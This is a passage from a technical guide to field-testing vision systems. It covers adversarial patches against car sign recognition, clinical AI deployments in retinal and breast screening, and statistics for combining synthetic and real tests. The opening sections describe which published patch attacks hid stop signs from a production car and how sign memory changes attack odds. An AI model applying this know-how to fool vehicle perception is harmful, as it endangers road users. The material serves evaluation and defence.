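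The researchers printed patches meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the cars. The cars' software is closed, so they optimised the patches on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them also working on the cars. They used three published attack methods, RP2, SIB and FTE, with each detector, which gave six patches for each type of sign. One car recognised both types and the other three recognised one each, which made 30 combinations of car and patched sign. They tested each combination in three drives and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

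| Car | Successful patches, stop sign | Successful patches, speed limit | Keeps a detected sign in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 of 6 | Not recognised | No |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | Not recognised | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | Not recognised | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for patches transferred to other models, but they mostly counted video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, so the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks from their descriptions because nobody had published the code. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better on the detectors used in the original papers, so poor copies are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

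The low average doesn't show that the cars are safe, because it measures the risk from an attacker who picks a method, a sign and a car at random. A real attacker would ignore the 28 patches that failed and use one of the two that succeeded, both of which hid the stop sign from C2 on every run.

Earlier results were also a poor guide to which patches would work. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but one of its patches fooled C2 every time. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed production car, but it failed against all four cars tested. The detector used to optimise a patch also mattered. RP2 worked on C2 only when optimised on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when optimised on YOLOv5.

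Three runs per combination give only a rough estimate of how often a patch works. If a patch works on 63% of drives, it still fails three times in a row about 5% of the time. Likewise, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably not change the results, since all three runs agreed in every combination. That agreement is fair evidence that the results were stable that afternoon, but weaker evidence that they would hold on other days.

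The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is hard to justify because the figure includes every car sold by five brands. The researchers tested one model from each of only four brands, and a brand may use different cameras or software in its other models.

### How memory changes the effect of an error

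Wang and colleagues found that C2, C3 and C4 keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, which is a likely reason why success in single frames overstated the danger. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, all three systems behaved every time as if it were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for three seconds at most.

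To hide a sign from such a system, a patch has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign has to work only once. If an approach contains 20 independent moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, the chances are:

hiding a sign = p^20

showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)^20

A patch that hides the sign at 90% of moments hides it for the whole approach in only about 12% of approaches, while a false sign that works at 10% of moments gets into memory in about 88% of them.

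The same rule applies to ordinary faults. A branch that covers a sign for most of the approach may do no harm if the car had a clear view earlier. A reflection that looks like a speed limit sign for a second could stay in memory until the car has passed it. Success rates per frame or per view, like those from REAP and AdvScene, therefore can't be used to estimate how many drives end in an error.

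This calculation assumes that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames probably aren't, because they show almost the same picture. If the outcome were the same at all 20 moments of a drive, the hiding patch would work on 90% of drives instead of 12%, and the false sign on 10% instead of 88%. The real values probably lie between these extremes, and finding them requires tests on whole drives.

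Wang and colleagues' own metrics allow the success rate to vary with distance:

SysHA = Π f_i^(d / (nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − g_i)^(d / (nvt))

SysHA is the estimated success rate for hiding a sign over a car's whole approach, and SysAA is the estimated rate for showing a false one. The distance d at which the car normally detects the sign is divided into n segments, and f_i and g_i are the shares of frames in segment i on which the hiding and false-sign attacks succeed. If the car travels at speed v and must see a sign for at least time t to store it in memory, it has d / (vt) separate chances to store the sign during the approach. The formulas spread these chances evenly over the segments, but they still multiply the probabilities as if the chances were independent.

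SIB's hiding patch worked in 87.1% of frames on the model it was optimised on, about three times as often as SIB's false sign. The success rates for a whole approach, which take memory into account, reversed the order, with 45.1% for the patch (SysHA) and 87.6% for the false sign (SysAA). All three hiding attacks together worked in an average of 39.1% of frames on six other models, but their SysHA was only 12.6%. Wang and colleagues calculated SysHA and SysAA from frames and did not test false signs on the four cars.

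The calculated rates depend heavily on t, which is known only to be one second or less. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, it gets about two chances to do so during a 30-metre approach at 30 mph, and a patch that works in 90% of frames would succeed 79% of the time. If one frame (0.05 seconds) is enough, the car gets about 45 chances and the same patch would succeed less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t between these two, so their metric is better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one would work on a particular car.

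The test speed may also have made the cars look more resistant to the patches than they would be on a street. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, which gave each car six times as long to detect a sign as it would have at 30 mph. With t at one second, the formula gives the same patch a 24% chance of success at 5 mph and a 79% chance at 30 mph.

Memory can't explain the whole result. C1 no longer retained the sign after 20 seconds but resisted all six patches, while two patches fooled C2 even though it did retain the sign. The scoring may be part of the reason, because an attack on a stop sign failed if the car displayed the sign before passing it. A brief detection could therefore have been enough even for C1. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor, and they couldn't inspect the software to check.

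How close a car must be when a patch makes it misread one sign as another depends on how the car handles repeated readings. If the car keeps its first reading, the patch has to work from far away, but if later readings replace earlier ones, a speed-limit patch has to work just before the car passes the sign. A tester would have to find out which rule the car follows before choosing where to take the photographs.

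### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

The people who operate a system can affect its results as much as its software. Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and doctors look for it in photographs of the retina. According to MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's model was expected to give a result within ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

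Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses who used the model in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses often worked in poor light and screened dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their photographs for falling below a set quality. At first, patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

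Rejecting a blurred photograph can be right, because the blur may hide disease. But accuracy on the accepted images leaves out the patients whose images were rejected. If software rejects the images of 200 out of 1,000 patients and is right about 95% of the rest, only 760 patients, or 76%, get a correct answer. A field report should give the rejection rate next to the accuracy and record what happens to the patients whose images were rejected.

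The team in Thailand addressed the problem by changing the protocol, without needing a new model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the ungradable images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey. A patch test that darkened part of each retinal image could have revealed the system's weakness to poor light, but not that patients missed a day of work as a result.

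The prospective study *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* measured a model's accuracy on 7,651 patients in Thai primary care between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients received the model's recommendation on the spot, but a regional specialist also checked every image as a precaution. Other retina specialists supplied the reference labels, so the labels didn't depend on the model or on the person checking it. Accuracy was 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with disease.

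### Mammography trials

The largest field studies of image-reading software come from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

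The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round (or within two years of the last round). These cancers provide labels that don't depend on anyone's reading of the mammogram. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if the data ruled out a 20% increase, and the data did. The interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

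Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. These figures measure the software and radiologists working together, so they don't show how the model would perform alone, or whether it could safely replace one of the radiologists in a clinic that always uses two.

The trial's earlier interim analysis was harder to interpret. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, but some of the additional cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening catches the dangerous ones, but the researchers had to wait years to count them.

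#### When users choose whether to use the system

In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI-supported viewer. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The share of women recalled for more tests was about the same.

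The radiologists' choice of viewer nearly spoiled the comparison. The worklist showed which examinations the software had marked as normal, and some radiologists read those in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. The group read without AI therefore contained more of the suspicious examinations. The radiologists had practical reasons for switching. For example, the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four breast images together.

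Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group. The correction changed the results a great deal. Before it, detection was only about 8% higher with AI (6.4 compared with 6.0 per 1,000), and the recall rate was clearly higher (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000). The correction is reasonable, but a remaining bias of several points is possible. A check that used a placebo in place of the AI should have found no difference, and it found one of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. MASAI avoided this problem because it assigned participants to groups at random.

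PRAIM also came close to a silent trial. The software scored every mammogram, including those in the control group, where it would have raised 3,140 warnings but showed none. The trial was not fully silent, because the "normal" marks were visible in the worklist and changed how radiologists worked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read without seeing the AI results. Any examination with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had selected it, so the study also produced follow-up for women whom only the software had flagged.

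In PRAIM's AI group, the software displayed 2,233 warnings after a radiologist had judged an examination to be clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. A test of the model alone would have counted every correct warning as a success, even if a radiologist rejected it.

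### Field testing in NIST's ARIA programme

Some tests use real people but staged tasks. ARIA, a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has three levels: model testing, red teaming (a deliberate search for harmful behaviour) and field testing. NIST defines field testing as regular use by people in "pseudo-real world conditions", so it only approximates a field evaluation.

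The latest published results come from the pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes seven applications from five organisations and three scenarios, including meal planning. All the applications used written conversation, so the pilot contains no evidence about vision models. NIST concludes that the pilot shows the three levels can be used together, but that methods are still needed for a wider range of contexts and for measurement uncertainty. A planning manual for tests of this kind followed in September 2026, according to NIST's list of publications. For a vision team, the useful part is the division of labour between the levels, because a staged session with drivers or nurses can reveal a confusing display before anyone relies on it.

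### How many images a field test needs

The number of independent images needed to estimate an error rate p to within E either way, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the required sample size is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would quadruple it.

The formula doesn't work if a test finds no failures. In that case, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit is about 1%, and with one failure it is about 1.6%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 trials would take about 300,000 trials with no failures.

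The precision of an estimate often depends on a count much smaller than the number of images. Only women with cancer contribute to an estimate of sensitivity, and estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 of them. PRAIM found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, so a similar programme would have to screen about 40,000 women to find that many. MASAI's confidence interval was wide because only about 175 of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial had interval cancers.

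#### Repeated images from one site

Images from one site share a camera, lighting and staff, so their errors tend to occur together. The formula given earlier for bursts of frames, n / (1 + (k − 1)r), also applies here, where k is the number of images from each site and r is the correlation between errors at the same site.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible. But if the average error rate is 1%, it means that the rates at individual sites typically differ from the average by about 1 point, which is easy to imagine when some clinics are dark and others well lit. Here is what it does to three test plans:

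| Sites | Images per site | Total images | Equivalent independent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 9,500 | about 900 |
| 95 | 100 | 9,500 | about 4,800 |
| 200 | 90 | 18,000 | about 9,500 |

More images from the same ten sites would hardly help. As k grows, the equivalent number approaches the number of sites divided by r, which is 1,000 for ten sites, so even a million photographs couldn't give the margin of 0.2 points. A tester with a fixed budget should usually add sites before images. A pilot at a few sites gives a rough first estimate of r.

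The rule for zero failures needs the same correction. Three hundred passes by one sign on one afternoon without a failure are good evidence about that sign in that light, but they don't establish a 1% upper limit on the failure rate across a city.

### Where field tests fall short

Some tests are too dangerous to run in the place of use. Putting a patch on a public stop sign to see whether cars stop would be irresponsible, so Wang and colleagues used an empty roof and kept the patches out of sight of the road. Time also limited the number of runs. Three runs with each of 14 signs took over two hours per car, and they estimated that 30 runs would take at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. Deliberately testing at many light levels would take even longer.

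Missing labels are harder to notice. In breast screening, a woman whom every radiologist clears doesn't have a biopsy, so PRAIM could count the cancers that screening found but not yet those it missed. Road tests similarly lack labels for distant signs at night. Labels from a second source, such as a survey of sign positions, help if that source is up to date.

The sites that agree to take part may also be unusual. PRAIM's sites were all already using the AI system. Clinics with old cameras or slow connections may be less likely to volunteer, but the Thai study suggests that a system may perform worst in such clinics. The tester should record which sites refused and why, and compare their equipment and patients with those of the sites that took part.

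Privacy can limit what the team keeps, because road cameras record faces and number plates. PRAIM's researchers worked with anonymised data, which makes it harder to recheck a doubtful case. Blurring a face or a plate is also a patch perturbation, so a team that has to blur its stored frames should run the detector on the originals first and check on a sample that blurring doesn't change the results.

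The system also changes over time. PRAIM's software went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models, so its results are an average over several versions. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a mammography model on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score was about the same (44.5% and 45.0%). So an update can improve one result and leave another unchanged. A team that has kept its silent-trial inputs can run each new version on them within hours, but learning how users respond to the new outputs requires another live test.

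## Combining synthetic, human and field evidence in one evaluation

Field trials are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to use cheaper tests first to decide whether a trial is worth running and what it should cover. Pairing each field test with a synthetic one can also make the trial smaller. A hypothetical road-sign detector shows how the stages fit together.

### Stating the claim

The detector's makers want to sell it for rural roads, where branches often grow over signs. They claim that in dry summer weather, in one region, a car with the detector misses at most 12% of speed-limit signs that have 10% to 60% of their area covered by foliage. The claim must hold separately by day and by night.

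A miss means the car hasn't displayed the speed limit by the time it passes the sign. The unit of evaluation is therefore one pass by one sign, and every later stage has to use it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, likewise calls for validating predictions against paired real outcomes at "clearly defined evaluation units".

The team also needs a list of signs to draw from at random. Here the road authority's register gives each sign's position and how much of the sign was covered by foliage at the last summer inspection. Without such a list, the team would stop and narrow the claim to roads it could survey.

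### Exploring with edits and checking them with people

The team has survey footage of the signs from winter, when the branches were bare. They paste boxes and cut-out leaves of various sizes over the signs in different positions, and find that the detector fails most often when leaves cover the first digit. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic images a "probe" for failure modes and treat it separately from the gap between synthetic and real images.

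If the detector missed most signs with only 20% covered, the team would check a few dozen real signs with that much cover. If it missed most of those too, the team would repair the detector before spending more on testing. If the detector never failed, the team would try harsher edits but would still need the field trial.

People then read the speed limits on edited signs and on real signs with the same amount of cover. If they read 95% of the real signs but only 70% of the edited ones, the pasted leaves probably lack the gaps that real foliage has, and the team would redo the edit. If people could read neither kind, the branches would need trimming however well the detector performed. The team would still count those signs in the field trial, because cars will pass them.

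### Matching a sample with photographs

A weakness found with edited images may not exist on the road. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) proposes writing a formal description of the failure and searching labelled sensor data for real examples that match it. The team could search its archive this way for signs with the first digit covered. If the detector reads those correctly, the failure may come from the edit.

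To learn how well the edits predict individual results, the team also drives past 60 covered signs by day and runs the detector on edited winter footage of the same signs. The real and synthetic results have a correlation of 0.7. With 60 pairs, the true correlation could be between about 0.54 and 0.81, which is still high enough to be useful. If the correlation had been close to zero, the team would have used the edits only to find faults and planned a field trial without them.

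### How paired tests save field trials

Suppose the team draws many cases at random, runs the synthetic test on all of them and drives only a random few. It can then estimate the real miss rate as:

estimate = real mean + λ * (mean of all synthetic results − mean of paired synthetic results)

The part in brackets corrects for chance differences in which signs the team drove past. If the detector misses 11% of the edited signs in the paired sample but 10% of all the edited signs, the drives probably included slightly more than their share of hard signs, so the estimate should come down by an amount that depends on λ. Error in the synthetic miss rate doesn't bias the estimate, because it affects both synthetic means equally on average.

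Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derived the variance of this kind of estimate for tests of vehicles and robots. With the best λ, it is:

variance = (σ² / n) * (1 − r² * N / (n + N))

Here σ² is the variance of individual real results, n is the number of pairs and N is the number of additional synthetic trials. The best λ is the slope of the line that predicts real results from synthetic ones. When N is much larger than n, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − r² times its original value.

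With r = 0.8, that is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so about 360 paired trials give the same precision as 1,000 unpaired ones, provided there are plenty of additional synthetic trials. With ten additional synthetic trials per pair, the team would need about 420 pairs, and with only one per pair it would need 680. The benefit also shrinks quickly as r falls. At r = 0.5, the team would still need 750 drives even with unlimited synthetic trials.

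Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to predictions from any machine-learning model, and robotics researchers now use simulation results as the predictions. The original method fixes λ at 1. If the real and synthetic results have equal variance and synthetic trials are abundant, the variance of its estimate is 2(1 − r) times that of the ordinary average of the real results. This ratio is 0.40 at r = 0.8 and reaches 1 at r = 0.5, so below 0.5 using the synthetic results increases the variance. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solved this by choosing λ from the data. When the synthetic results are uncorrelated with the real ones, λ falls to about 0, which leaves the ordinary average of the real results.

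#### Measuring the right correlation

The value of r must come from individual trials of the system under test, not from a correlation across models. For example, the patch test ranked the invented models A, B and C correctly, and their error rates in the test and on the road have a correlation of 0.99. But the signs that one of these models misses in the patch test may be unrelated to those it misses on the road, in which case r is 0 and pairing doesn't reduce the number of drives needed. Someone who put 0.99 into the formula would wrongly conclude that about 20 drives could replace 1,000.

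Overall success rates, like those of Yuan and Zhang, don't supply r either, because they don't show how often the paired results agreed.

If each result is only "missed" or "found", r can't reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. For example, if the detector misses 5% of edited signs and 20% of real ones, r can't exceed 0.46, even if every sign missed in the edited footage is also missed on the road. A harsher edit may help, and so may using the detector's confidence score as the synthetic result.

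### Savings in vehicle and robot tests

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a car and a four-legged robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a version called SureSim to test robot arms that pick up objects. One control program was a diffusion policy trained on a single task, and the other was π0, a more general model.

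| Study | What the test measured | Pairs | r | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Car's distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues | Robot's error in following a set speed | 200 | 0.07 | Under 1% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Diffusion policy's score with varied objects | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues | π0's score from four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
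| Badithela and colleagues | π0's score from three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |

In the driving test, 138 pairs of real and simulated samples plus 781 additional simulations gave the same precision as 807 real samples. With a correlation of 0.995 between real and simulated results, unlimited simulations would reduce the number of real samples needed by 99%, so the number of simulations was the main limit. The reduction would probably be smaller for a sign detector, because the simulator reconstructed the recorded drives, and distance to another vehicle is probably easier to reproduce than a missed sign.

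For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small network that predicted real results from the simulation and the speed command. This raised r to 0.62. They say the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training. The variance was only about 6% lower than with all 200 real tests used directly.

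With r = 0.72 and 700 additional simulations, the variance formula gives a saving of about 48%, but Badithela and colleagues measured only about 25% with SureSim. Much of the difference is probably because they fixed λ at 1 and used intervals that remain valid for small samples but are usually wider.

The last two rows of the table show how much r depends on the mix of conditions. The fourth starting position was harder than the others, both in simulation and in reality. When it was excluded, the simulation could no longer predict which trials would go badly. An edit can likewise have a high r across easy and hard signs but a low r among signs of similar difficulty, so the team needs to calculate r for each condition it reports.

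Badithela and colleagues also averaged 20 simulations for each real start, with slightly different starting points, to reduce noise in the simulated result. A patch tester could similarly paste leaves in several slightly different positions and average the results.

*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent robot study, used only 20 pairs at a time to estimate how often a robot could grasp a letter-shaped block. The estimates were checked against 300 real trials, in which the robot succeeded 65% of the time. Three sets of 20 real trials gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. Adding 1,000 simulations changed these to 70%, 66% and 71%. It is encouraging that the estimates moved closer together and the largest error shrank from 10 points to 6. The standard deviation across the three sets also fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points, which would be a drop of about 95% in variance,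 but three sets are too few to measure the improvement reliably.

### When road conditions differ from the pairs

The correction is unbiased only if the paired cases and the additional synthetic ones are random samples of the conditions the claim covers. Suppose the team runs its trial in July and estimates a miss rate of 9.3%, but wet yellow leaves raise the true rate to 16% in October. The edited footage still has green leaves, so the estimate for October would stay at 9.3%. More synthetic trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure, so the team needs new pairs from October.

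The team can reweight its results if only the mix of conditions changes, for example because more signs are heavily covered in late summer. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that a difference in inputs between the labelled and unlabelled data changes the quantity to be estimated, so the team has to decide which mix the result should describe. Reweighting can't account for a condition missing from all the pairs, such as wet leaves.

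Even careful studies may not meet the sampling condition exactly. Badithela and colleagues used about 120 physical objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but took the additional simulated objects from a separate collection. They removed simulated objects unlike the physical ones, but the two groups were still not random samples of one population.

With small samples, the estimated variance may also be too low. Badithela and colleagues tested intervals of the kind used in *Sim2Val*, using one simulator in place of reality. Their results suggest that as they added simulations, the intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. The team should therefore be cautious about a narrow interval based on only a few misses.

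The method also estimates an average, which can hide rare but serious failures. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, note that plain random sampling is inefficient for such failures. They suggest weighting real trials differently, guided by simulation. The weighting helps only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of the bias it introduces.

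### Running the trial and using its failures

The team samples 3,300 covered signs for the daytime test and 2,200 for the night test, then edits the winter footage of each, also darkening it for the night test. It picks 300 of the daytime signs and 200 of the night signs at random to pair with road recordings, and drives past each once. The edits use the register's figure for cover even for signs the team has visited, because editing the paired signs more carefully would make them differ from the rest. Annotators identify the misses on the road without seeing the synthetic results. If many recordings were missing or late, the team would stop and fix the equipment before continuing.

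By day, the detector misses 24 signs in both tests, 6 only on the road and 9 only in the edited footage. The real miss rate is therefore 10.0%, and r is 0.74. The synthetic miss rate is 11.0% for the paired signs and 10.0% for all 3,300. The best λ is 0.70, so the estimate is 10.0% + 0.70 × (10.0% − 11.0%) = 9.3%.

The 95% interval runs from 6.9% to 11.7%, which supports the claim. The drives alone would have given an interval of 6.6% to 13.4%, and the team would have needed about 590 drives to match the precision of the 300 pairs.

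At night, the detector misses 8 signs in both tests, 28 only on the road and 16 only in the edited footage. Because the correlation between the two tests is only r = 0.15, the edited footage barely improves the estimate of 17.8%. The whole interval lies above 12%, so the claim fails. On the edited footage alone, the detector would have passed with a miss rate of 11%. The daytime pilot did not reveal this problem, and adding a few dozen nighttime pairs to it would have taken little extra work.

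The team next looks at the 28 night signs missed only on the road. In many of the recordings, the headlights light up the leaves while the sign behind them stays dark, which the edit didn't reproduce. The team adds the recordings to its test set and builds an edit with bright leaves. Engineers can use both to check a repair, but they need new random drives at night to estimate the repaired version's miss rate.

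Results from earlier versions of a driving program can reduce the number of new drives needed to test the latest one. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on such results and used its predictions as the synthetic results for the latest version. This cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4% compared with using the latest version's 200 results alone. Results from the United States similarly cut the variance of an estimate for Germany by 15–20%. Both experiments scored recorded or simulated driving, so the reductions in variance may differ on real roads. The older results only train the network, and the trials in the estimate must still come from the conditions the claim covers.

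The team reports day and night separately. If 80% of passes happen by day, the average miss rate is about 11.0%, which is below the limit and would hide the nighttime failure.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | At most 12% of passes missed | At most 12% of passes missed |
| Conditions covered | Rural roads in one region, dry summer weather, speed-limit signs 10–60% covered by foliage | The same, after dark |
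| Real passes | 300, with 30 missed | 200, with 36 missed |
| Synthetic trials, including pairs | 3,300, with 330 missed | 2,200, with 242 missed |
| Correlation across pairs | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Estimated miss rate | 9.3% | 17.8% |
| 95% interval | 6.9–11.7% | 12.6–23.1% |
| 95% interval from real passes alone | 6.6–13.4% | 12.7–23.3% |
| Result | Claim supported | Claim rejected |
| Not tested | Rain, snow, autumn leaves, towns, other regions, other signs, adversarial patches, later versions of the detector | The same |
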